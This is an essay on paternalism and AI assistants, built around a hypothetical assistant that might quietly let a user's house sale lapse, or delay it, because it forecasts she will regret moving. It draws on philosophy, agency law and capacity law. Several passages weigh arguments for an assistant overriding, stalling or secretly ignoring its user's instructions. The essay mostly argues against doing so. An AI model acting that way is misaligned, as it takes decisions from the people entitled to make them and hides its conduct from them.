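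Even where the assistant passes Raz's test, the test doesn't justify quietly overriding Ana. Raz's authorities give directives for people to follow. The assistant acts as an authority if it says "don't sell" and Ana complies because she knows its record, but not if it silently lets Friday pass, because then it hasn't directed anyone to do anything. The test could show that Ana ought to listen to the assistant, but it would take a further argument to show that the assistant may act against her when she doesn't.

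Stephen Darwall thinks that Raz's service conception attributes authority to people who don't have it, an objection Star and Delmas discuss in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*. An example in *Identity Threat* helps to show why. Ursula may accept that Tina is better at choosing where Ursula should study and still deny that Tina is entitled to guide her choice, because being right about someone's education doesn't by itself give anyone a say in it.

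Writers on AI have begun to apply these ideas, though mostly to public power. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) uses Raz's account to discuss generative AI in law-making, and suggests that he meant it to cover every kind of authority, including that of parents and governments. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) distinguishes whether an AI system's decisions are justified from whether it has proper authority to make them, and considers authority the more open problem. Better forecasts of Ana's future help only to show that the assistant's decisions are justified.

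### Is Ana's order evidence or an order?

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) compares two hospital patients who need a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands the surgery and refuses because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl refuses too, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and believes conspiracy theories about his doctor. Suppose each man goes without the tube because he doesn't want it.

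Groll argues that the two refusals still play different roles. The person deciding for Carl should weigh his refusal along with everything else that affects his good. Forcing the tube on him might terrify him, and letting him have his way might be good for him in itself. If his refusal outweighs the rest, Groll calls it *substantially decisive*. Bob's refusal is *structurally decisive*, which means it settles what the doctor should do without being weighed against his good. If the doctor announced that she had considered Bob's wishes and decided against surgery, he could fairly reply, "It was not your decision to make!"

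An assistant could make the same mistake while doing everything Ana asked. For example, it might score her loneliness on the coast at −5 and the value to her of running her own life at +7, then sell the house because the total is +2. If a better forecast had put the loneliness at −8, the total would have been −1 and the assistant would have let the offer lapse. Ana gets her sale in the first case, but the assistant makes the decision in both. Counting autonomy as part of her good therefore gives her only the protection that Carl has.

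Groll's distinction also helps to show which part of a stated view a forecast can defeat. Ana has said both "I'll be happy there" and "sell the house." The first is a claim about what is true, and it loses force as evidence against it builds up. It would be absurd for the assistant to reply, "I know that's false, but your saying it gives me a reason to believe it." The second is an order, and the assistant could sensibly reply, "I know no good will come of this, but you've told me to, and that's a reason to do it." So the assistant may still have to sell the house after it stops believing Ana's prediction.

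Van Oosterum calls this approach to paternalism the "exclusionary strategy" and finds in it essentially the same mechanism that Raz used to explain authority. But the roles are reversed, because Ana's directive now excludes other reasons and the assistant has to stop weighing them.

Carl loses his authority because he can't understand the choice and judge it. Bob can, so he keeps his, even though his doctor knows far more about feeding tubes than he does. A superhuman assistant wouldn't put Ana in Carl's position, because its greater ability doesn't make her any more confused.

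Ana's authority has limits. Groll notes that Bob can refuse surgery but can't necessarily demand it, since the doctor may have reasons to decline that have nothing to do with Bob's good. Similarly, the assistant could refuse to sell to a buyer who is laundering money. On this view, Ana can insist only that the assistant not refuse purely for her own sake.

Groll admits that he hasn't explained why overriding a competent person is wrong when the person overriding them is correct. He suggests that paternalism toward competent people is wrong when it rests partly on the belief that they will fail to use their judgment well. Yet that belief is sometimes justified, and a superhuman assistant would often be justified in holding it. He calls this a hard question and says answering it would require an account of what makes autonomy valuable.

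Groll's *Paternalism and Rights* (2018) describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts and has ignored her doctors' warnings that she may lose her hearing within a year. According to Sheintul's *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022), Groll holds that hard paternalism always violates a competent adult's right. On this view, a friend who hid Fatima's car keys before a concert could wrong her even if the friend was correct about the danger to her hearing. That explains why accuracy isn't enough, but someone who doubts that people have such a right will want to know where it comes from.

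### The salt and the score

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, divides autonomy into *sovereignty*, having the last say over one's own affairs, and *nonalienation*, living in line with one's own deep commitments. He imagines that his daughter won't pass him the salt because she is worried about his health, even after he tells her that he understands the risk and wants it anyway. He has no deep commitment to salt, so her refusal doesn't alienate him from anything he cares about. It still violates his autonomy, because what goes on his dinner is up to him.

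The distinction matters for an assistant that can predict what Ana would agree to if she were calm, informed and true to what she cares about. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*. A common objection is that it is no more use than hypothetical water is to a thirsty person, but Enoch thinks it can matter for nonalienation. If an unconscious patient would have refused a blood transfusion because she is a committed Christian Scientist, doctors have some reason not to give her one. They would have much less reason if she would have refused only out of an anxiety she wished she didn't have. Similarly, if Ana were unconscious when the deadline came, her assistant should determine which choice fits her commitments.

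But Ana is awake and has decided. Enoch says that hypothetical consent is not consent when sovereignty is at stake. He gives the example of a composer who seems to have made a mistake in her score. Correcting it may even respect her sovereignty if she isn't there. If she is there and insists that it isn't a mistake, someone might still change it out of loyalty to her deeper musical commitments, but they couldn't claim to be respecting her sovereignty. Similarly, Enoch says, a dictatorship that governed in line with all its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. An assistant that enforced Ana's commitments over her objections would also be acting as a dictator, even if it knew those commitments perfectly.

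Enoch leaves open how the two concerns are related, and better prediction makes that question more pressing. Perhaps sovereignty matters only because people who get the last say usually live by their own commitments. If so, there would be no reason to give Ana the last say whenever the assistant knew her commitments better than she did. The salt example suggests that sovereignty matters in its own right, since no deep commitment is involved and the refusal still seems wrong. Someone who disagrees could reply that we resent the daughter out of habit, one we formed when nobody could predict us very well.

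### Which Ana is giving the orders?

Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known warning against overriding people in the name of what they really want, in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". Some philosophers had described freedom as self-mastery, in which a higher, rational part of the self should rule a lower part full of passing desires. Berlin worried that anyone who claimed to know what your true self wants could ignore everything you say, force you to do the opposite and call it your freedom. He distinguished this from openly coercing people for their own good, which he thought could sometimes be justified.

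An assistant that told Ana "your true self wants to stay" would be doing what Berlin feared. The best reply is that the 80% forecast is about the actual Ana, who will probably wish next February that she had stayed. That wish would be as real as Monday's order, and anyone could check the forecast by asking her, which isn't possible with a claim about an ideal self.

That reply works well while the assistant only makes forecasts, but less well once it acts on them. If it lets Friday pass, Ana won't move and so won't come to regret moving, which means the assistant will have acted on behalf of a future Ana whose existence it prevented.

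People can also regret a choice without wishing that someone had forced them out of it, as Feinberg points out. The assistant could forecast both, and might find an 80% chance that Ana will regret moving but only a 10% chance that she will wish it had secretly let the offer lapse. If her future judgment should govern, the 10% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to override her, and it favors selling.

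Even if both figures were 80%, the answer would be the same for Feinberg. He imagines someone dragged kicking and struggling out of a police state into a democracy. The move gives that person more freedom but still violates their right to govern their own life. On his view, predicting that Ana will be grateful wouldn't give the assistant permission either.

### The case for stopping her

Sarah Conly defends the kind of open coercion that Berlin contrasted with talk of true selves. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people so often choose bad ways of getting what they want that governments should sometimes stop them by law, for example by banning cigarettes. Such a ban must work, serve people's own long-term goals, have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and be the most efficient way of getting those benefits. Conly doesn't think this is disrespectful, because she thinks that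 respect should fit people's real abilities and that people are worse at choosing than they like to believe.

Her argument gets stronger as forecasts improve. Suppose 100,000 people make Ana's choice after hearing the warning, and 80,000 of them will come to wish they had stayed. If the assistants had kept all of them at home, only 10,000 would have wished they had moved. By deferring, the assistants allow 70,000 more people to regret how things turned out. If the regret is deep and lasting, "it was their decision" may sound like an excuse. Under sovereignty, an assistant also defers whether the forecast is a dull winter or ten years of despair, which can seem callous.

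The numbers count against deference, and defenders of sovereignty should admit it. But Conly's argument doesn't clearly apply to a settled choice. A smoker who wants a long life more than cigarettes has chosen a bad means to his own end. Trying life by the sea is itself Ana's end, and she has already weighed it against the risk of regret. To justify stopping her, the assistant would have to say that she has ranked her ends wrongly, which is the kind of judgment Conly tries to avoid. If it says instead that she hasn't really taken in the risk, it is denying that her choice is settled.

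Feinberg asks readers who favor interference to imagine being the person interfered with. They would welcome correction if they were wrong about a fact, but would not want someone else's answer forced on them if the disagreement was about which risks are worth taking given their own values. He concludes that there must be "a right to err". In response to the charge of callousness, he accepts that sovereignty is all or nothing. A single foreign fishing boat violates a nation's waters just as a squadron of jets violates its airspace, though less seriously. Anyone who finds this too rigid can narrow the range of choices over which a person is sovereign, perhaps leaving out seat belts, but it would be strange to leave out where a person lives.

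A law also differs from an assistant in that citizens can read a cigarette ban, argue about it and vote out the people who passed it. *Governing the Algorithmic City* doubts that the most powerful AI systems could meet even a basic requirement of publicity, and an assistant that silently missed Ana's deadline certainly wouldn't meet it.

People who want protection from their own choices can ask for it. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish, but they distinguish "consented guidance", which a user authorizes, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the user's goals. If Ana told her assistant in January to hold any house sale for a month, it would be following her instructions by waiting in June. Feinberg's comparison with nations also applies. Britain can grant Scotland some local autonomy and remain sovereign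 because it can take the grant back. The hard case is when Ana cancels the January instruction on Monday, which raises the question of whether she had meant to let herself cancel it.

Both sides can accept every forecast in this dispute. They can also agree that running her own life is part of what is good for Ana. They divide over the following premise:

> If stopping Ana would leave her better off, even after counting what she loses by not deciding for herself, that is enough to justify stopping her.

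Someone who thinks a person's right to decide depends on her own good will accept the premise that an assistant may overrule her whenever that would leave her better off. Feinberg rejects it, and no improvement in the assistant's accuracy could show that he is mistaken, because the premise already assumes that the assistant is right about what would leave her better off. He concedes that he can't prove his own view, and hopes only that readers will recognize it in how they think about their own lives. Readers can test this by imagining an agreement that lets an assistant overrule them whenever it calculates that they would be better off. Some people would sign, and Feinberg would let them. But anyone who thinks the assistant needs a signature has already rejected the premise, which doesn't require consent.

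## How does better detection of flawed choices widen paternalism?

Feinberg would let Ana make a mistake as long as the choice was really hers. If it wasn't, for example because she was misinformed or drunk, he would let someone stop her temporarily. So an assistant that was good enough at noticing flaws in how she made decisions could interfere with most of them and still accept everything he wrote about her right to decide.

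### The man on the bridge

Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes that a person acts paternalistically toward someone else when three things are true:

- The act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person hasn't consented to it.
- The only reason for it is the belief that it will be good for them.

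An assistant that quietly let Friday pass would meet all three conditions. It wouldn't meet the second if Ana had asked it in January to hold up any sale, or the third if it refused to sell because the buyer was laundering money. Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to define. Showing Ana a flood map presumably doesn't interfere with her liberty, but hiding the buyer's email does.

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone who saw him could grab him without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. In Dworkin's version, nobody can warn the man because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist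 has to let him go. *Hard paternalism* allows interference for the chooser's good even when the choice is informed and voluntary, so a hard paternalist might keep holding on.

*Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes Feinberg's conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it has to step in temporarily to find out whether the conduct is voluntary.

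### When is a choice voluntary enough?

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg counts a choice as less than voluntary when the chooser is ignorant or mistaken about something, coerced or manipulated, drunk or drugged, too upset to think straight, or too rushed to think at all. Hardly any choice is free of all these defects, so Feinberg asks only whether a choice is voluntary enough, and he requires more as the possible harm gets bigger, likelier or harder to undo. A man who has had three beers can order a pizza, but if he wants to sell his car to somebody he met at the bar, his friends should probably make him wait until morning.

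Sensible friends already follow this rule, but it means that a defect too small to matter in most decisions can matter in the biggest ones. Being slightly tired is no reason to stop Ana from ordering lunch, though it could be a reason to stop her from selling her home, which she can't buy back.

### What the estate agent doesn't see

Ana is 58, speaks clearly, and signs where her estate agent points. He would notice if she were slurring her words, but he wouldn't know, as her assistant might, that she slept four hours, that she had a row with a neighbor on Sunday, that her brother has called three times to ask when she is coming, or that an article she read about coastal prices was wrong.

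Researchers are already building systems that look for this kind of thing. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs on twelve people's computers for at least four days each. They want it to infer, for example, whether someone is anxious about sending a draft to collaborators. They use these findings to offer help, not to block anything. The diagnosis can easily change. In one of their examples, the system may infer that a person who juggles administrative tasks is overcommitting if they also volunteer for extra work, or procrastinating if they have a pile of unfinished important tasks instead.

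Suppose five kinds of defect (say misinformation, social pressure, fatigue, low mood and haste) each independently affect a fifth of choices. Then about 33% of choices (0.8⁵) have none of them, so about 67% have at least one.

Some observers will miss these defects. A person who notices each defect one time in ten will find something wrong with about 10% of choices (1 − 0.98⁵). A system that notices each one nine times in ten will find something wrong with 63% (1 − 0.82⁵). People's choices and the rule about when to interfere are the same in both cases.

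These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Tired people are often rushed and low as well, and if all five defects always occurred together, only 20% of choices would be flawed. But the list of defects could be much longer. *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2021) mentions that Wikipedia had recorded more than 175 cognitive biases. If 175 biases each independently affected just 2% of choices, 97% of choices would have at least one.

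Suppose that 100 choices out of 1,000 are bad enough for a hard paternalist to stop. People choose badly partly because they are tired or misinformed, so perhaps 90 of the 100 have some defect of this kind. A soft paternalist who spots the defect in only 9 of them has to allow the other 91. One who spots all 90 defects may be able to stop 90 choices. The two kinds of paternalist still disagree about the last 10, where somebody has chosen badly without any such defect. Otherwise they now permit the same interference, and the soft paternalist hasn't given up any principle.

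Arneson objected to an early form of this, arguing that a strict standard of voluntariness often confuses choosing voluntarily with choosing rationally, and so authorizes interference whenever people act against their own interests. He also denied that only calm, deliberate choices are authentic. Ana may have bought her present house after one twenty-minute visit and made the right choice.

### Keeping soft paternalism small

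The obvious remedy is to ignore minor defects. If only a quarter of the defects in the example were serious, each kind would occur in serious form in 5% of choices, and the share of choices with a serious defect would fall from 67% to 23%. Tests of mental capacity work a bit like this, since most tired or unhappy people pass them. But somebody has to set the threshold, and Feinberg's rule lowers it for decisions like Ana's house sale, so it protects that decision less than it protects her choice of lunch.

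A better test is whether the defect changed the choice. Suppose Ana gave her order at 11:40 on Monday night, tired and after two glasses of wine. If she had told her sister the same thing on several sober mornings since the spring, the wine probably made no difference. If only one defect in ten changes what a person chooses, only about 10% of choices are flawed by this test.

To apply this test, the assistant has to predict what Ana would have chosen without the defect. Rizzo and Whitman point out that biases can offset each other, so removing one can make a choice worse. Suppose the coast would really be a 7 for Ana and home a 6. She overrates the coast by 2 points, but her exaggerated dread of moving takes 2 points off, so she rates it a 7 and rightly decides to go. An assistant that corrected only her optimism would put the coast at 5 and conclude that a clear-headed Ana would have stayed.

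The bridge example suggests another limit, since the passerby holds the man only until they know whether he understands. On this model, the assistant may inform Ana or delay her, but may not decide for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Feinberg the view that others may give us information or point out defects in our reasoning, but must respect our choice if we then make it voluntarily. Since Ana has until Friday, the assistant could ask her again on Wednesday morning, when she is rested, and sell if she gives the same answer. That would also test whether tiredness had changed her choice, without the assistant having to predict her answer.

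Some people want this limit for assistants with much smaller jobs. In focus groups about assistants that manage privacy settings, users wanted to approve the assistant's decisions and be able to override them, though all the users came from one Dutch law faculty (Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi, 2025, *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*).

A delay can still amount to a veto. If the offer expired at midnight on Monday, waiting until Ana was rested would be the same as refusing to sell. The assistant also has to stop checking at some point. On Wednesday it may find that Ana is rested but in a hurry, and on Thursday that she has been talking to her brother again.

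Rizzo and Whitman describe a similar problem in economics. When someone seems well informed and still chooses something unexpected, an analyst can always say that they weren't paying enough attention. In an experiment Rizzo and Whitman discuss, Allcott and Knittel (2019) told people how much they could save on fuel, in terms as concrete as trips to Hawaii, and quizzed them to make sure they understood. This had no significant effect on which cars they bought. The buyers may have cared more about legroom, or some other bias may have affected them. Since checks can never rule out every bias, an assistant should probably get only one pause per decision, or some other small number that Ana knows in advance.

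The assistant should also look as hard for defects in choices it approves of as in choices it doesn't. Suppose Ana had typed "turn the offer down" at 11:40 on Monday night, after the same wine and the same four hours' sleep. If the assistant would have obeyed at once, the wine isn't its real reason for hesitating over the sale. Developers could check for this by giving an assistant thousands of pairs of records that differ only in the person's instruction. Some difference in how often it hesitates would be fair, because Ana may get another chance to sell but can't undo a sale. When two choices have the same stakes, the assistant should question each about equally often.

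People often fail to set aside their own preferences when they choose for others. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) let participants decide whether to leave another person, the chooser, free to pick between a lottery and a safe sum or to impose one of the two. Participants intervened over 60% less often when the chooser had full knowledge of the lottery, much as a soft paternalist would recommend. But when they intervened, their own preference affected what they imposed about as much as the chooser's did, even if they knew the chooser's preference for certain.

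Participants also leaned toward safety. They imposed the safe sum in 79.6% of cases where they and the chooser both preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 52.2% of cases where both preferred that. An assistant that learned from human judgments about when to step in might pick up both habits, and would then find more wrong with moving to the coast than with staying put.

### Sunstein's choice engines

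Sunstein has long seen findings about human error as an argument for some paternalism, and in *The Storrs Lectures* he raised the possibility that understanding such errors "opens greater space for paternalism". He now defends what he calls *choice engines*, AI systems that help people choose products and other things by supplying information and correcting for bias. They aim to reduce *internalities*, the costs people impose on their future selves, for example by buying a cheap fridge that is expensive to run. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* lists some of the biases he has in mind, including undue optimism, inertia, and a preference for $10 today over $20 in a month.

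In *Brave new world?* (2025), Sunstein argues that choice engines could help with all this while preserving people's autonomy. He insists on a high degree of freedom of choice because people care about different things. Instead of letting Ana's deadline pass, a choice engine for houses might take the much milder step of putting the flood risk and the forecast of regret at the top of the listing and still letting her press "buy".

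He worries that the engines might share human biases or have new ones that nobody can anticipate. Companies or officials might use them to exploit the weaknesses they detect, and the engines might deceive or manipulate people, so he wants legal safeguards. Better detection increases the danger of exploitation, because someone selling Ana a house can use the knowledge that she is tired and suggestible on Monday night as easily as someone protecting her can.

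Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the idea's greatest danger is "that it works". If the engine knows better than the chooser, Mill's argument from self-knowledge no longer protects freedom of choice, even if people can opt out. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) goes further, warning that large-scale AI nudging threatens to become "a kind of soft totalitarianism".

That seems too strong for a system that ranks fridges sensibly. But Cosmos Institute is right that the opt-out needs some other basis. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein also appeals to autonomy and individual dignity, and his case for the opt-out depends on them. Something like Feinberg's personal sovereignty could justify the opt-out even when the engine is right.

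### What if the paternalist knows enough?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge of local circumstances that is scattered among millions of people. Rizzo and Whitman make the same objection to paternalists, most fully in their book *Escaping Paternalism*. To improve on people's choices, a policymaker has to know what they truly prefer, how biased they are, and what they already do to counter their biases. A man who allows himself dessert on weekends looks on Saturday as if he is breaking his diet, when he is following it. Policymakers also need to know how people differ. In one study that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29% of people gave too much weight to the present in decisions about money, but 37% gave too much weight to the future. A policy that pushes everyone toward patience would push the second group in the wrong direction.

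This objection is much weaker against a personal assistant, which doesn't need one policy for millions of people. After observing a person's dessert choices for a few weeks, it should be able to work out their diet. Rizzo and Whitman had already conceded that policymakers with all the relevant information could potentially make people better off by their own standards (*Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, 2010, a summary of their first article on the subject). Devereaux doubts that data alone can supply this information. *The Nudge Wars* argues that policymakers with large amounts of data and predictive software would still face knowledge problems if people's considered choices emerge from repeated feedback.

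Part of the objection would hold even if the assistant predicted perfectly. Suppose Ana is patient about her pension and impatient about moving to the sea. The assistant can predict both attitudes correctly and still not know which one is the mistake. Rizzo and Whitman note that one could make such a person consistent by applying the more patient attitude everywhere, or the less patient one, or something in between. She may also have good reasons to treat the two cases differently, or may not have made up her mind. If the assistant reports that impatience has distorted her decision to move, it has chosen a standard for her.

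Rizzo and Whitman's other main objection is that mild paternalism tends to grow. In the early 2000s, Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler recommended nudges that left every option open. By 2021, Sunstein's leading example was a fuel-economy rule that nobody could opt out of, and he was asking, if we know that people choose wrongly, "why should we insist on freedom of choice?" In *Slippery Slopes in Paternalist Policymaking* (2019), a chapter of their book, Rizzo and Whitman blame this partly on vague concepts, which make policies easy to expand gradually. Policymakers can also be overconfident and biased toward action.

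An assistant could expand its role in the same way, through steps that might each spare somebody a regret. One version delays a house sale when the owner is drunk, the next also does so when she is exhausted, and a third when her messages suggest she is feeling low.

Slippery-slope arguments often prove less than they seem to, and Sunstein may be right about fuel economy. But even if a developer published a fixed list of defects and stuck to it, the assistant would interfere more often as it got better at detecting them. If "too upset to think straight" is on the list, for example, an assistant that gets better at detecting upset will step in more often even though the list hasn't changed. To hold interference steady, the developer would have to limit how often the assistant steps in or what it may do when it does.

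Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ask when an AI system might acceptably "constrain, redirect or resist" a user's stated preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing. They also ask what should happen if the system's assessment conflicts sharply with what the user wants, and they leave both questions open.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest training models to resist, when needed, short-term preferences that conflict with long-term goals the user has stated, and building memory systems that favor reflective values over impulsive requests. The word "stated" gives Ana some protection, since she can say what her goals are. But haste is one of Feinberg's defects, so an assistant that gives less weight to impulsive requests is already treating them as defective. How paternalistic this is depends largely on what "resist" means. They compare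 a good assistant to a lawyer or doctor who guides a client but leaves the final choice to them. A lawyer can resist a client's plan by arguing against it and still carry it out if the client insists.

### The flood map and the lonely winter

In the second version of Ana's example, she mistakenly thinks the house on the coast doesn't flood, and the case for soft paternalism is strong. Her mistake is serious, it probably changed her choice, and a map could correct it. The assistant may delay buying the house long enough to show her the map. It has less reason to delay selling her old house, since she may want to move anyway and look for a house that is less likely to flood.

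If Ana studies the map and doesn't believe it, she is unlike the man on the bridge, because she has heard the warning and thinks it is wrong. By Feinberg's list, she is still acting on a mistaken belief. The assistant could offer to send a surveyor. But if disbelieving the assistant counted as a defect, Ana could remove it only by agreeing. Once she has had a fair chance to check, the assistant should buy the house.

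In the third version, Ana and the assistant disagree mainly about how she will feel. She expects to be happy, and the assistant predicts that she will be lonely. If a wrong forecast of one's own feelings counts as ignorance, an assistant that forecasts better than Ana will usually find ignorance when they disagree, and soft paternalism will let it act. She could overrule the assistant only in the fourth version, where she accepts its forecast and wants to go anyway.

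An 80% chance of regret differs from a flooded kitchen, though, because Ana may have reasons for thinking she belongs to the other 20%. At 99%, it is harder to deny that she is simply mistaken. At either figure, the assistant can most safely say that she is ignorant of the forecast and the reasons for it. It can fix that by telling her on Wednesday morning, although its wording may affect her answer. If she still says "sell", the only remaining defect it can point to is that she disagrees.

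## What do law and medicine do when someone else may know a person's wishes better?

Lawyers, doctors and relatives often have to act for people who have heard their advice and disagree with it. Courts, legislatures and professional bodies have written rules about when these helpers may act on their own view of what the person wants or needs. The rules cover most versions of Ana's story, as well as cases in which the person can no longer say what they want.

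### What an agent may assume

In US law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under their control, as a broker does for a seller. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules, which courts often follow. An agent has authority to do something if the principal's "manifestations" give the agent good reason, at the time, to think the principal wants it done. Manifestations are whatever the principal has communicated to the agent, in words or by conduct.

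So the agent's belief has to be about the principal's wishes and rest on what the principal has told the agent. When Ana types the developer's name by mistake, an assistant that knows what she told her sister can't reasonably believe that she wants to sell to the developer. But it may not have authority to sell to the family either, because she named them to her sister and not to the assistant, so it has to ask her.

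Agents must also obey all lawful instructions about what they do for the principal, with no exception for unwise ones. A separate duty requires them to act loyally "for the principal's benefit". Reading that as permission to let Friday pass, as an overconfident assistant might, is hard to reconcile with the duty to obey, and the more specific loyalty rules mostly forbid agents to profit at the principal's expense, for example by taking a secret commission. An agent who can't bear to carry out an instruction may resign, but the resignation takes effect only when the principal has notice of it. If Ana's assistant resigned openly on Monday, she would have until Friday to find someone else.

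These rules do allow some forecasts. An agent's authority ends when new circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". Suppose Ana gives her order on Monday and boards a long flight, and the house on the coast burns down on Wednesday. If she was selling only to buy that house, the assistant should wait until she lands. Here the assistant is forecasting what Ana would say now if someone told her about the fire. The 80% is different because it is a forecast of what she will wish next year, and she can know about that forecast and still assent on Friday.

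Although a forecast of a person's wishes can end an agent's authority under this rule, it can't give the agent new authority. Even if the assistant were sure that Ana would love the coast, it couldn't sell her house unless she had asked it to.

These rules apply only to agents who are persons, so they don't bind Ana's assistant, but they show how courts have handled the same problem between people.

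### The client who settles for less

Lawyers often predict the result of a case much better than their clients do. Yet under Rule 1.2 of the American Bar Association (ABA) model rules of conduct, a lawyer must abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and whether to settle, and must consult the client about the means (quoted in American Bar Association, *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021). Each state can adopt or change the model rules. An official comment on Minnesota's version, published by the Minnesota Legislature, gives the client "the ultimate authority" over the purposes of the work, within the limits of the law and the lawyer's professional obligations.

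For example, suppose an injured man is offered $200,000 to settle, and his lawyer correctly estimates that he has a 70% chance of winning $500,000 at trial, which is worth $350,000 on average. If he says he would rather take the money and stop thinking about the accident, the lawyer has to settle. She may tell him he is making a mistake, and she may be right that he will later think so too.

By the same division, moving to the coast is Ana's objective, and the wording of a counteroffer is a means to it. The assistant could use its own judgment about the wording after consulting her in general terms. The line isn't always clear. Renting for a winter before selling might look to the assistant like a better means to the same end, but leaving for good may be part of what Ana wants.

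The ABA has a separate rule, 1.14, for clients who have trouble making decisions. Its governing body replaced the old version on February 9, 2026 (American Bar Association, *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal*, 2026). Stanley (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Michigan Rule of Professional Conduct 1.14 and Its Comments*, asks Michigan to adopt the new text and explains what was wrong with the state's existing rule. That rule names guardianship, in which a court gives someone else power over a person's decisions, as one thing a lawyer might seek, and some lawyers therefore took it to be the preferred response. An AI assistant given a list of protective steps might likewise treat a step as preferred because it is on the list.

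Under the new rule, a lawyer may take protective action only when the lawyer reasonably believes that all of the following are true:

- The client has substantial difficulty understanding information, evaluating it, or making or communicating decisions, even with suitable help.
- The client risks substantial harm unless someone acts.
- The client can't adequately deal with that risk.

Ana may be at risk of a miserable winter, but she has no difficulty understanding or deciding, so a lawyer could not use this rule to stop her. If a client meets the rule's conditions, the lawyer can take action as mild as giving the client time to reconsider, and has to tell the client about it. When somebody else asks a court to appoint a guardian and the client objects, the client's lawyer may not argue for the appointment.

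The comments on the rule could give a better forecaster some influence, because the factors they list for lawyers to consider include whether a decision fits the client's "known long-term commitments and values". An assistant with thirty years of Ana's messages could list many ways in which moving doesn't fit. But people change their minds about how to live, and the comments give equal prominence to whether the client can explain the decision. Several states were considering the new rule in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA, State Bars Urging Attorneys to Pivot From Guardianships* (2026).

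### Unwise but capable

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs when one person may decide for another. It starts from a presumption that people can make their own decisions. Someone lacks capacity for a particular decision only if they can't do at least one of four things:

1. understand the relevant information
2. retain it, if only for a short time
3. use or weigh it in deciding
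4. communicate the decision by any means

The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance, which can be temporary, in the working of the mind or brain. Others must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and nobody may treat a person as incapable merely because the decision is unwise.

Better detection of flawed choices could lead to more people being judged unable to decide, but these requirements prevent much of that. Two glasses of wine and four hours' sleep may well have affected Ana's order on Monday night, but she could probably still do all four things. Optimism about the coast isn't an impairment of the mind in the Act's sense. Even if an assistant found ten biases in her reasoning, it would still have to show that an impairment had left her unable to decide.

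A court decides on the balance of probabilities whether someone lacks capacity, so any probability over 50% is enough. The assistant's 80% doesn't meet that standard because it is the probability that Ana will regret moving, not that she lacks capacity. The assistant could also be 99% sure that she has capacity.

Improved forecasting could still make the test harder to pass. The relevant information includes the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of each option, and a superhuman assistant can foresee a great deal. Ana might have to understand that she could be lonely and also how people like her fared in their third winter. If she doesn't believe the forecast, an assessor might say she hasn't really weighed it. The Act offers some protection, since Ana needs only to be *able* to understand and weigh the information, given a simple explanation, and doesn't have to reach the assistant's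 conclusion.

A capable adult can still be overruled by honest mistake. A carer who takes reasonable steps to check whether someone has capacity, and reasonably but wrongly believes they lack it, is generally not liable for acting in that person's best interests.

### Best interests or will and preferences?

Once a person lacks capacity, others must act in the person's *best interests*. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explain that Parliament left the phrase undefined because the Act covers so many different decisions. Whoever decides must consider all the relevant circumstances, including the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced their decision, and the views of their carers. The decision-maker must also encourage the person to take part, and must consider whether a less restrictive option would work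 just as well.

Suppose Walter, who has advanced dementia, wants to stay at home with his dog, though he keeps falling on the stairs. His wish and a good forecast of what he would have chosen ten years ago both count, but neither settles the matter, which is also how Groll treated Carl's refusal of the feeding tube. The person deciding can weigh both against the danger of another fall and still move Walter to a care home.

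The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention of the same name, rejects this approach for adults. Its *General comment No. 1* (2014) calls on states to replace "best interests" with a person's "will and preferences". If these remain unknown after significant efforts, the decision should follow the best interpretation of them. Others should therefore start from Walter's wish to stay and look for ways to make it work, such as a stairlift or a bed downstairs. The committee also insists that safeguards respect a person's right "to take risks and make mistakes".

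It also objects to capacity tests, on the grounds that they discriminate against disabled people and that they presume an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind, then take away a basic right when the person fails. A superhuman assistant might resolve the concern about accuracy, but it would not resolve the objection that people should not lose a right by failing a test.

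In 2018 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities corrected its definition of the systems it wants abolished, changing an "and" to an "or". A system now meets the definition if it has any one of three features, including deciding by a person's objective best interests instead of their own will and preferences. Many countries have kept such systems. A collection by the International Disability Alliance (2025) quotes the committee's concern about the large number of disabled people under guardianship in Finland.

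Critics of the committee worry about people whose will and preferences conflict. Walter may want to stay at home and also want never to be in pain again. Better prediction seems likely to help more under this standard than under best interests, because this standard is about what Walter wants. But the legal scholar Skowron warns against assuming that the "best" interpretation is the most accurate one. If two readings of Walter fit everything he has said and done, someone has to decide which to act on, and greater accuracy won't settle it.

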